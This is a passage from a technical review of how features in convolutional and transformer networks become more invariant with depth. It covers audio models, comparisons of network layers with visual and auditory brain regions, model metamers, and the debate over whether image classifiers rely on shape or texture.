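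Lee, Largman and colleagues (2009), in *Unsupervised feature learning for audio classification using convolutional deep belief networks*, found filters that resemble whole speech sounds. They trained a two-layer convolutional deep belief network, the type in which Goodfellow and colleagues measured invariance to shifts and rotations, on unlabelled recordings of English sentences. Each first-layer filter covered all frequencies and about 70 milliseconds. The filters that responded most to vowels had horizontal bands at low frequencies, and those that responded most to "s" had energy spread over high frequencies, as the sounds themselves do.

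They then trained classifiers on each layer's responses. They did the same with two more networks, one trained on a collection of music, for recognising genres, and one trained on classical music, for recognising artists. With the fewest labelled examples they tried, the accuracies were:

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Speaker's identity (168 people) | 74.5% | 62.8% |
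| Music genre (5 genres) | 66.1% | 62.5% |
| Musical artist (4 artists) | 67.6% | 67.7% |

Lee and colleagues interpret the gender result as a sign that the second layer had learned more invariant features. The drawback was that the second layer was worse than the first at telling individual speakers apart, although with eight labelled sentences per speaker the gap narrowed to 97.9 per cent for the first layer against 95.2 per cent for the second. For recognising phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of a language, the second layer offered little improvement over the first. Lee and colleagues had expected this, because a first-layer filter spans about the length of most phonemes. The best layer for a category of sound may therefore be the one whose receptive field matches the duration of those sounds.

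The model of Młynarski and McDermott shows how a second layer can become more specific and more tolerant at once. Its first layer describes a sound as a sum of short learned patterns that start at different times. When one speaker says "one" twice, the same patterns appear in roughly the same order but with different strengths. The second layer therefore doesn't encode the exact strengths s. It treats each as a random draw from an exponential distribution,

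p(s) = (1/λ) · e^(−s/λ),

and encodes how the typical strength λ varies over time for many patterns together. Strengths of 4 and 6 are both unsurprising if λ is 5, so the two recordings can have nearly the same second-layer description. That description is also more specific, because it refers to a combination of patterns. Here the designers built in the invariance, while training determined which patterns belonged together. Some second-layer units grouped similar patterns, and others responded in opposite ways to dissimilar ones.

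### Starting from the waveform

Computing a spectrogram is already a large step towards invariance, because it keeps the magnitude of each frequency and discards the phase. A network that takes the raw waveform has to learn this step. For example, delaying a 1,000-hertz tone by half a millisecond reverses the sign of a filter's response, so a ReLU would set a previously positive response to zero. To detect the tone reliably, the network needs copies of the filter at several phases and a later unit that combines them.

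Dieleman and Schrauwen (2014), in *End-to-end learning for music audio*, trained networks on waveforms to assign descriptive tags to music. The networks learned by themselves to separate frequencies and developed features that tolerated shifts in phase and time. However, they did not outperform a network trained on spectrograms.

One suspected cause was the first layer, whose filters were several hundred samples long and so had to cover every possible phase. Lee, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Sample-level Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Music Auto-tagging Using Raw Waveforms*, replaced these long filters with a deeper stack of short ones. They scored networks by the probability that a clip with a given tag ranks above a clip without it. The score rose steadily from 0.866 with first-layer filters of 729 samples to 0.906 with filters of 3 samples, about the same as the score of their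 best spectrogram network. Each time the filters were shortened, a layer was also added, so the experiment can't separate the effect of filter length from that of depth.

Short filters can't distinguish similar frequencies. As a rule of thumb, telling two frequencies apart takes a stretch of sound about as long as one cycle of their difference, so N samples at 22,050 samples per second separate frequencies about 22,050/N hertz apart. The recursion for receptive fields then shows how slowly this network can build up what a spectrogram provides at once:

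| Convolutional layer | Receptive field (samples) | Duration | Separable frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.14 ms | 7,350 Hz apart |
| 2 | 9 | 0.41 ms | 2,450 Hz |
| 3 | 33 | 1.5 ms | 668 Hz |
| 4 | 105 | 4.8 ms | 210 Hz |
| 5 | 321 | 15 ms | 69 Hz |
| 6 | 969 | 44 ms | 23 Hz |

By the sixth layer, a unit can cover about as much sound as one column of Choi's spectrogram. Comparing "early" or "late" layers across sound networks therefore means little unless the networks take the same kind of input.

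Using activation maximization, Lee and colleagues found that first-layer filters fell into three frequency bands, the most that filters three samples long allow. They sorted the units in later layers by the frequency to which each responded most. These frequencies rose slowly among the low-frequency units and steeply among the high-frequency ones, and this pattern grew stronger with depth. The network thus had more units for low frequencies, in line with the mel scale, although that scale was not built in. *Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition* reports that a speech network trained on waveforms also learned familiar banks of frequency filters, but that wide-band filters were important too.

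In a later version of the music network, described in *Sample-level CNN Architectures for Music Auto-tagging Using Raw Waveforms*, Kim, Lee and Nam (2017) added a step to each of the nine blocks. The step averages every feature map over time and uses the averages to calculate a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each map. They measured how much these multipliers varied between music with different tags. The variation was highest in the first block, fell sharply, stayed low up to the fifth block and then rose until the last, whereas in image networks it grows steadily with depth.

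The first block's multipliers were high for classical music, which tends to be quiet, and low for metal, which tends to be loud. Kim and colleagues concluded that this block evens out the volume. In *Comparison and Analysis of SampleCNN Architectures for Audio Classification*, Kim, Lee and Nam (2019) confirmed that the first layer is sensitive to loudness. They also tested speech and everyday acoustic scenes, and the multipliers generally became more class-specific with depth. The first layer was an exception, particularly for music.

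Loudness is one of the least abstract features a sound network can detect, yet it separated genres well here. A layer whose responses differ strongly between classes is therefore not necessarily abstract, since the classes may differ in a simple physical property. The same could happen with photographs if, for example, one class mostly had dark backgrounds.

### Pitch and speaker in recent networks

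Most of the recent layer-by-layer studies of sound examine transformers or networks that generate sound, not convolutional classifiers. *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (2026) notes that this kind of analysis has received less attention in audio than in computer vision.

*Unsupervised Learning and Representation of Mandarin Tonal Categories by a Generative CNN* (2025) examined a convolutional generator that turns a short code into spoken Mandarin, a language in which a syllable's pitch contour distinguishes words. The researchers averaged each layer's feature maps, converted the result to sound and compared its pitch contour with that of the finished output. The correlation was 0.26 in the last hidden convolutional layer, 0.078 in the one before and about zero in the one before that. In this network the layers closest to the sound carry the most pitch information, which fits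 the usual account if we count depth from the sound. Even in the last hidden layer the correlation is low, and averaging could hide pitch that a layer encodes in differences between its feature maps.

*Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* found that pitch and two measures of how energy is spread over frequencies were also concentrated in units towards the late layers, which are again nearest the sound. *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models* (2025) found a related contrast in networks that remove noise from speech. The encoder responded similarly to noisy and clean speech, while the decoder was highly sensitive to noise. Invariance depends on which part of the task a layer performs, as in the image-segmentation networks of Lin and colleagues.

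The recent evidence on networks that go from sound to meaning comes from transformers. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025) trained probes on speech models that have convolutional layers only at the input. Pitch was easiest to read in early layers and tempo in much deeper ones, while the speaker's gender was easy to read throughout. The best layer for identifying the speaker varied between models, and was layer 19 in wav2vec 2.0-Large. In several large models, speaker identification accuracy fell in the middle layers and then rose again.

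*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) measured how well pitch could be decoded from the layers of Google's Gemma 4 12B, a language model that accepts sound without a separate audio network. A linear probe explained 46 per cent of the variation in pitch at layer 24 and 24 per cent at layer 48, the last. Information about phonemes, which are more abstract than pitch, was strongest in the middle of the network but faded more completely, almost vanishing by the end, perhaps because the last layers of a language model have to predict text.

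This differs from what neuroscientists found in the image classifier described earlier, where an object's position was easiest to read from the top hidden layer. Pitch may be easier to read from the input than position is, since a spectrogram displays it directly. But the speech models also differ from that classifier in architecture and training objective, so the difference may not be due to sound itself. Applying the same probes to convolutional classifiers of images and of spectrograms would help separate these explanations.

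## Comparing network layers with stages of the brain

The idea that features become more abstract and invariant with depth came from studies of the visual cortex, and neuroscientists have since compared trained networks with the brain directly. In monkeys and humans, information about objects passes from the primary visual cortex, V1, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. V1 neurons respond to edges in small parts of the image, while groups of IT neurons distinguish objects despite large changes in position, size and angle. If successive layers match successive brain regions, findings about the regions are indirect evidence about the layers.

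### Fitting a layer to a brain region

Researchers present the same images or sounds to a network and to a person or animal. They record brain activity with electrodes or with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. They then model the response r of one voxel or electrode site to stimulus x as a weighted sum of a layer's responses h_k:

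r(x) ≈ b + Σ w_k · h_k(x).

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Fit the weights on some of the stimuli, with a penalty on large weights, because a layer usually has far more units than there are stimuli.
2. Predict the responses to the remaining stimuli and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
3. Repeat this for every layer and note which one predicts best.
4. Check whether the best layers for successive regions come in the same order as the regions.

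Brain responses vary even when the stimulus is the same, so researchers often correct for noise. If two recordings of one site's responses to the same stimuli have a correlation of 0.49, even a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation of only √0.49 = 0.7 with either recording. A measured correlation of 0.56 is then corrected to 0.56/0.7 = 0.8.

Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* why the map from a layer's activations to neural responses has to be linear. If any nonlinear map were allowed, it could include all the later layers, so the first layer could predict the responses as well as any of them.

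Representational similarity analysis measures how differently a layer responds to each pair of stimuli, does the same for a brain region, and correlates the two sets of differences. It needs no fitted weights, but it counts every unit in the layer, including those with no counterpart in the brain.

### Early and late visual areas

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) compared a four-layer convolutional network with recordings from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 of two macaques. The animals viewed computer-generated objects like those in the decoding study described earlier. The researchers had optimised the network to recognise other objects, without using any brain data.

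Each successive layer predicted IT better than the one before, and the top layer explained 48.5 per cent of the variance that was not due to noise. The third layer matched V4 best, at 51.7 per cent. The lower layers predicted IT responses only for a limited range of positions and poses, and this range widened with depth.

IT distinguishes object categories, so any model that does the same might predict its responses fairly well. To check this, Yamins and colleagues tested a hypothetical model that was given the category of every object. It predicted IT responses less well than the network did and explained almost none of the variance in V4, so category information alone could not account for the network's match to the brain.

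They did not record from V1. *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2014) covered more of the pathway, using fMRI recordings of one person viewing 1,870 greyscale photographs. Güçlü and van Gerven matched each voxel with the layer that fit it best, out of eight in a network trained on ImageNet. The lateral occipital complex (LOC) is a human brain region that responds to objects.

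| Region | Average best layer | Correlation of predictions with recordings |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| V2 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| V4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| LOC | 4.9 | 0.30 |

The order is as expected, but the predictions are weaker in later regions, partly because the recordings there are noisier. The analysis also covers only 13 per cent of the 25,915 voxels, since the network could not predict the others significantly better than chance.

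Other methods give the same order. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* used representational similarity and found that low layers matched areas at the back of the brain and high layers matched areas further forward. *Brain2GAN* found the same progression in microelectrode recordings.

The order also depends on training. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks with the same architecture but different training. For most training tasks, V4 matched a later layer than V1 did. But V1 and V4 matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points.

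### Primary and non-primary auditory cortex

The auditory cortex has a primary region surrounded by non-primary regions, parts of which respond selectively to speech or music. Alexander Kell and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network to recognise words and musical genres, then used it to predict fMRI responses to 165 everyday sounds. The middle layers best predicted responses in the primary region, and deeper layers best predicted those in the non-primary regions.

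This was only one type of network. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) tested nine public networks and ten of their own against fMRI recordings from two groups of listeners, one of 8 and one of 20. All ten of their own networks and five of the public ones predicted responses in the auditory cortex better than a standard model with fixed filters. Others did much worse than that model, so doing well on a sound task doesn't guarantee a match with the brain.

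In nearly all of the 15 better networks, non-primary regions matched deeper stages than the primary region did, though the last stages were almost never the best match. The three non-primary regions didn't differ significantly from one another, so the evidence supports two steps rather than a long sequence.

Representational similarity gave the same general order but often matched regions to different stages. The best stages under the two methods were only weakly related (R² = 0.21), although each method's results were consistent across the two groups of listeners (R² of 0.87 and 0.94). The exact stage said to correspond to a region therefore depends heavily on the method.

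When Tuckute and colleagues shuffled the weights within each stage, the order disappeared. Receptive fields still grew with depth in the shuffled networks, so this growth can't produce the order without suitable weights. However, Ahmed and colleagues point out that shuffling can damage a network more than giving it new random weights. Trained weights are often large, and in the wrong places they can push units into a range where their responses hardly vary. Some of the difference between the trained and shuffled networks may therefore come from lost information.

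An fMRI voxel combines the activity of about 100,000 neurons, so it could hide a mixture of early-like and late-like responses. Ahmed and colleagues recorded small groups of neurons with electrodes in the auditory cortex of three squirrel monkeys. They played English sentences and monkey calls, and used the layers of six speech recognition networks, one of them purely convolutional, to predict the number of nerve impulses in every 50 milliseconds.

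Non-primary sites again tended to match deeper layers, but the best layers varied so much within each region that Ahmed and colleagues describe the hierarchy as "soft". Averages can hide this variation. As a made-up example, suppose the best layer is on average 35 per cent of the way through the network for primary sites and 45 per cent for non-primary ones, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for both. If both distributions are bell curves, a random non-primary site will match a deeper layer than a random primary site only 64 per cent of the time.

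Predictions were usually most accurate before the middle of the network and worsened in later layers. In one network, this decline mostly disappeared when the researchers trained it on varied sounds from internet videos, without the speech recognition training. The late layers of a speech recogniser may have become too specialised in letters and words to match a monkey's brain.

### Small differences between layers

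A best-layer plot assigns every region a layer, even if other layers predict its responses equally well. For example, Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, recorded from electrodes on the auditory cortex of nine people and compared the responses with speech networks, including one with seven convolutional layers followed by 12 transformer layers.

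In that network, transformer layer 1 best predicted activity in the primary auditory cortex, and layer 10 best predicted activity in the non-primary cortex. These two peaks suggest a clearer hierarchy than the full results support, because all 12 transformer layers predicted the primary cortex about equally well, and none did so significantly better than a model based on standard acoustic and phonetic measurements. The only informative result is that late layers predicted the non-primary cortex best.

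Near-ties also occur in vision. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* found that a convolutional layer fitted IT best, but used a fully connected layer for the rest of the analysis because it fitted about as well and had fewer units. The earlier comparison based on representational similarity found that the layers' similarity patterns were correlated with one another, which makes near-ties likely. Showing every layer's score with its uncertainty would keep readers from mistaking a small difference for a separate stage.

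### Accurate networks with a different order

In *Brain hierarchy score* (2021), Nonaka, Majima and colleagues measured how closely the order of layers in 29 image classifiers matched the order of visual regions in the brain. They predicted each network unit's activity from fMRI responses in five successive visual regions and noted which region predicted it best. They calculated the rank correlation between the units' layers and their best regions. The final score averages this correlation with one from the reverse analysis, which predicts voxels from units. Predicting one person's brain activity from another's gave a score of 0.59, a rough upper limit for the networks.

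| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Brain hierarchy score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57% | 0.42 |
| Inception-v1 | 70% | 0.27 |
| CORnet-S | 75% | 0.41 |
| ResNet-152 | 78% | 0.14 |
| NASNet-Large | 83% | 0.17 |

Across all 29 networks, the score fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.73. But in the same recordings, more accurate networks were better at predicting V4 (a correlation of 0.76) and higher visual areas (0.68). An accurate network can therefore match each region well even if those matches don't follow the brain's order. The review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* notes that Brain-Score, a widely used measure, would not detect this because it averages a network's fits to V4, IT and behaviour.

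Nonaka and colleagues suggest that skip connections carry early features into late layers, so a late layer can contain units that resemble V1. This fits the evidence that ResNet blocks often refine existing features instead of adding a new level. The effect seems modest, however, because AlexNet's score fell only slightly when the researchers added skip connections and retrained it. Networks with fully connected layers had much higher scores, and widening the filters of a late layer also raised the score, so combining information from the whole image may matter more. CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections, is fairly accurate and still follows the brain's order.

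### Separate networks for each visual area

In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) examined whether predicting brain activity requires a hierarchy at all. They trained networks directly on fMRI recordings of eight people, each of whom had viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. One model predicted activity in V1, V2, V3 and V4 from a single stack of layers, while the other had four separate branches, each trained on one area.

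The two models were about equally accurate, though the one with separate branches was slightly more accurate for V4. St-Yves and colleagues measured how much of each model's accuracy depended on the lower half of its layers. In the single stack, this share fell from about 60 per cent for V1 to 30 per cent for V4, as the usual account predicts. With separate branches, it was about 75 per cent for V1 to V3 and over 90 per cent for V4. The features that predict V4 therefore don't have to come from deeper layers than those that predict V1.

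Receptive fields grew from V1 to V4 in both models. St-Yves and colleagues suggest that this growth explains the order in a single stack, because later layers cover more of the image and so naturally suit features that match areas with large receptive fields. If so, the matches from V1 to V4 are mainly evidence that features cover more of the input with depth, and weaker evidence that they become more abstract. The study didn't include IT, where object categories matter most.

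### Feeding brain activity into a network

In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) argue that a layer and a brain region can have correlated responses without doing the same job. They reversed the usual mapping by predicting a layer's responses from brain activity. They then replaced the layer's responses with these predictions and ran the rest of the network. If V1 corresponds to an early layer, predictions from V1 activity should work best when inserted at that layer.

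They tried this with VGG-16 and recordings from two human fMRI studies and one macaque study. Activity from every region they tested, including V1, worked best when fed into a late layer. Yet a standard analysis of the same macaque recordings gave the usual order, with V4 matching earlier layers than IT did.

One objection is that early layers have so many units that brain recordings may be too coarse to reproduce their responses. Sexton and Love reply that recordings too poor to drive a layer can't establish that the layer and the region correspond. They also found that when they added noise to the network's responses, later layers tended to remove it, which counts against the objection that errors introduced early could grow on the way to the output.

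Their explanation is that IT sends information about objects back to earlier areas. In the macaque recordings, changes in V4's overall activity at first helped predict later changes in IT, but for the information that could drive the network's output, the influence initially ran from IT to V4. With such feedback, most activity in an early area could still reflect simple features, which the standard method detects, while a smaller part carries information about the object. The standard convolutional classifiers in these comparisons have no such feedback.

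Recent work on vision, such as *STSBench* (2026), still treats the order of layers and regions as established, but other results complicate it. Karami and colleagues could decode the orientation of patterns at every stage of the macaque pathway from V1 to IT, so simple information persists at the top of the brain's hierarchy, as it does in late network layers.

Du, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment*, used electrical and magnetic recordings from outside the head to identify which of 200 images a person had viewed. Matching the recordings to a middle layer worked 22 to 58 per cent better than matching them to the final output, in both ResNets and vision transformers. They compared layers on the test images, so the gains may be somewhat exaggerated. Because the recordings combine signals from many brain areas, they can't be used to test the order of regions, but the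 results show that a network's most abstract layer isn't necessarily its closest match to the brain.

### What a match shows about a layer

A fitted map is like a linear probe that predicts a brain response instead of a label. It shows what a weighted sum of units can reproduce, not what typical units do. Nonaka and colleagues used the 500 units most correlated with each voxel, and most of a network's units were not selected for any voxel. A layer can therefore match IT even if most of its units don't resemble IT neurons.

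The match may also depend on the choice of stimuli. Suppose a brain region responds to speech and a layer responds only to how quickly loudness rises and falls. Speech has a typical rhythm, so the layer could predict the region's response well across everyday sounds. A noise with the same rhythm would reveal the difference, because the layer would still respond and the region would not.

Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018), in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, tested a fixed-filter model of hearing in this way. They synthesised sounds that produced the same average responses in the model as natural sounds, then compared people's brain responses to both. On a scale where 0 means identical responses and 1 means no correspondence, the difference was 0.10 for an example voxel in the primary auditory cortex and 0.73 for one outside it. This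 contrast had been largely missed when the model was only used to predict brain responses. Model metamers apply the same idea to the layers of trained networks.

The images that Yamins and colleagues used reduce this problem for position, size and angle, because all three varied within every category and the backgrounds were unrelated to the objects. A weighted sum of units must be tolerant to predict a tolerant IT site across such images. The individual units don't have to be tolerant, because the fitted weights can combine several units that each respond to a different view.

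## Testing deep features against human perception

A network can label photographs as accurately as people do but ignore different information in them. To compare what networks and people ignore, Feather and colleagues synthesised metamers for successive layers of trained networks and asked people to identify them. The term "metamer" comes from colour vision, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if they excite the eye's three types of colour sensor equally.

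### Metamers made from noise

The method starts with white noise and changes it by gradient descent to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is the layer's list of responses to a natural image or sound and A′ its responses to the synthetic one. After 24,000 steps, Feather and colleagues kept the result only if it passed two checks. The responses had to match far better than those to random pairs of natural examples, and the network had to give the synthetic input the same label as the original.

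This search has a lot of freedom at a late layer. A colour image of 224×224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the last pooling layer of a ResNet-50 has only 2,048, so there are, to a first approximation, at least 148,480 independent ways to change the image slightly without affecting that layer. Any system that recognises objects has to ignore many changes, so this freedom is a problem only if people no longer see the same object after the changes.

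People did not have to find the metamer indistinguishable from the original. They can notice a change in lighting that has nothing to do with what an object is, whereas most of these networks had learned only one task. Feather and colleagues therefore asked only for the category or the word:

| | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 10 | 2 |
| Natural examples | 400 photographs | 400 two-second clips |
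| Possible answers | 16 categories | 793 words |
| Chance level | 6.25% | 0.13% |
| Participants | 22 for five networks, 21 for the other five | 20 |

Metamers from early layers closely resembled the originals, and people recognised them. Recognition fell with depth in all 12 networks and was near chance for images at the latest stages. Many of the late metamers looked or sounded like noise, although the networks still gave them the same labels as the originals.

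Late layers are therefore highly invariant, but much of their invariance is to changes that make the object unrecognizable to people. The same network can also have the opposite fault, failing when an image shifts by one pixel, a change that people don't notice.

Passing the metamer test proves little, because a layer that merely copied the pixels would pass perfectly. Each image's only metamer would be the image itself. If a layer fails, its features alone can't explain how people recognise things, though the brain may still have those features.

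Feather and colleagues also suggest that the brain may retain properties such as pose or a speaker's voice, representing them along separate directions from those used for the object or word. Training a network on several tasks at once might encourage this arrangement.

### What makes metamers recognisable

Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, so class labels are not the cause. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in both image and speech networks, while training with random changes of the same size did not. In the speech networks, altering the cochleagram, a spectrogram-like model of the ear's output, helped more than altering the waveform. Even with adversarial training, people recognised metamers from late layers less well than natural images and sounds.

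The benefit doesn't seem to come from robustness itself. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, those that best resisted misleading changes did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31). Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust versions of AlexNet. One reduced aliasing by blurring before subsampling, and the other began with fixed filters modelled on V1 and added noise to their responses. The anti-aliased network had much more recognisable metamers, but mainly at intermediate stages. Aliasing thus explains part of the mismatch at those stages, but the mismatch in the final layers must have another cause. How well a network predicted brain responses was also only weakly related to how recognisable its metamers were.

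Feather and colleagues tested whether networks share their invariances by giving each network's metamers to all the others. Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. If object recognition required these layers' invariances, other networks that recognise the same objects should share them, so much of the invariance in late layers seems to be specific to one network. Across 219 stages of the image networks, other networks tended to recognise the same metamers that people did. Both people and other networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more easily, which suggests that this training removes some of the network-specific invariances.

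A layer has vastly more metamers than anyone can synthesise, so researchers can test only a sample, and *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* warns that how they generate it can strongly affect the result. When Feather and colleagues added a penalty for rough images, people recognised more of an ordinary AlexNet's metamers, though fewer than with adversarial training. However, the smoothness of these images comes from the penalty rather than from anything the network has learned.

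Tausani and colleagues used an image generator that restricts the search even more, and in their test an ordinary network's late-layer images were the easiest to recognise. This is consistent with the metamer results, because their method held only one output unit's response steady, and stretching the representation in a late layer reveals only the invariance added after that layer.

### Measuring people's metamers directly

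These experiments begin with a network's metamers and then test people. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) instead measured how far they could change a photograph before people noticed. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only to choose the directions of change, three from each of its first, middle and last pooled layers.

The directions came from each layer's Gram matrix,

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk,

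where F_ik is the response of feature map i at position k. The sum runs over all positions. If one map responds to stripes and another to red, their entry is large when stripes and red occur in the same places, wherever those places are. The matrix therefore describes texture and leaves out layout. Kamao and colleagues calculated it for 1,000 photographs and extracted statistically independent components, scaled so that each had a standard deviation of 1 across the photographs.

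Eight people saw the original and the changed image in random order, followed by a copy of one of them, and said which one it matched. The program made the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after each mistake. It settles where two correct answers in a row are as likely as not, so p² = 0.5 and people are right 70.7 per cent of the time. With the images 4 degrees from the point where people were looking, the average thresholds were:

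| Layer | Threshold, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 50.7 |
| Middle | 0.51 |
| Last pooled layer | 0.17 |

The components account for different shares of the variation in each layer, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable. But by four separate measures of image difference, first-layer changes also had to alter the images most before people noticed them. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the first layer matches human perception less well than the later ones.

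Feather and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, but they tested for a different kind of error. Metamers reveal changes that people notice but that leave a layer's responses the same, whereas Kamao and colleagues looked for changes that alter a layer's responses but that people miss. Matching every response in an early layer preserves nearly the whole image, so people will recognise the result even if the layer's features are unlike those of human vision. Kamao and colleagues' newer study covers only texture statistics in one network, and directions based on many photographs may suit early layers poorly if sensitivity there depends more on the individual image.

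Another study, *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), asked people whether a synthetic scene was the same as the original. It compared their answers with the responses of an AlexNet trained to tolerate blur. For scenes generated from the places where a viewer had looked, people more often answered "same" when the network's responses to the two scenes were more similar. This was true of early, middle and late layers, so the result doesn't identify one level as the basis of the judgement.

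### Shape against texture

Metamers show what a layer ignores but not which features it uses. The usual account is that late layers combine parts into the shapes of whole objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this account with 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made the images with style transfer, which typically searches for an image that matches the deep-layer responses of one picture and the Gram matrices of another.

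People and networks chose from 16 categories. If n_s is the number of answers that named the shape's category and n_t the number that named the texture's,

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so they could recognise both cues separately.

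Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a random painting and trained a new ResNet-50 on the resulting images. Its shape bias was 81 per cent, so the architecture doesn't force a network to rely on texture. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2 per cent, compared with 76.1 for the standard network. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised the accuracy to 76.7 per cent.

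When Feather and colleagues made metamers from networks trained on the painted images, people found them as hard to recognise as metamers from ordinary networks. A network's classifications can therefore favour shape even if its late layers lack human-like invariances.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that intermediate layers may encode shape even when the network's final answer follows texture. The classifier may give the shape features little weight.

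### Classifying from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) tests how much ImageNet classification requires whole shapes by using networks that can't detect them. These networks, called BagNets, replace many of the 3×3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters, which limits the receptive fields in the last convolutional layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. A BagNet calculates 2,048 features for each patch, converts them into evidence for every class with a linear classifier, and averages the evidence over all patches, regardless of their positions.

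Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested these networks on both kinds of image. The table shows how often the correct class was among the network's top five:

| Patch width | Share of image area | Ordinary ImageNet | Painted textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| Whole image (ResNet-50) | 100% | 92.9% | 79.0% |

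Small patches are enough to classify most ordinary photographs but are much less useful when the textures are misleading. Some of the evidence the BagNets used came from outside the object. For example, they often identified the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it.

The features in the last layer of a BagNet can distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, although no receptive field is wider than 33 pixels. Features can therefore become much more useful for recognising categories without covering much more of the image. This also means that accurate ImageNet classification by an ordinary network is weak evidence that its late units detect whole objects.

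BagNets show that a network can classify images using local features, but not that ordinary networks do so. To look for similar behaviour in VGG-16, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that approximately preserved their local features. The network's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, while people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise.

They also hid several patches, first separately and then together. In a BagNet, the effects of hiding patches that are far enough apart add up. If hiding a bicycle's wheel lowers the score for "bicycle" by 3 and hiding its saddle lowers it by 2, hiding both lowers it by 5. A network that uses the arrangement of the wheel and saddle needn't follow this rule. VGG-16 nearly followed it for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks departed from it more, which suggests that these networks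 use larger spatial relationships. The test measures class scores, so it would miss a late unit in VGG-16 that detects an arrangement but hardly affects the score.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise several objections to tests that use images combining two objects. The texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives a network more texture than shape to work with. The texture also includes colours and pieces of contour. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. Finally, the cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict needn't be the one it depends on in ordinary photographs.

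Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting images into a grid and shuffling the pieces, smoothed away texture with a filter that largely preserves edges, and removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the results. These are the percentages of their original accuracy that they kept:

| | Shuffled 3×3 grid | Shuffled 6×6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
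|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. However, the shuffled pieces have artificial edges, and modern training often includes images with missing or altered regions, which may prepare networks for this test.

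These results conflict with the BagNet results less than the paper's title suggests. In the 6×6 grid, each piece is about 37 pixels wide, so a window 33 pixels wide fits inside a piece at only about (5/37)² of positions, or 2 per cent. In the 3×3 grid, the share is about a third. Fine shuffling would therefore damage nearly all the patches that a BagNet uses, even though a BagNet does not use global shape. The basic ResNet-50 also kept 83 per cent of its accuracy with the coarse grid, so it depended little on how the large parts of an object were arranged. The remaining dispute is whether to call the small patterns it needs "texture" or "local shape".

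Jiang and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that fine shuffling may simply destroy more information about the category than smoothing does. They estimate the damage with a fixed set of wavelet features that doesn't depend on any of the tested networks. If J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them,

damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images).

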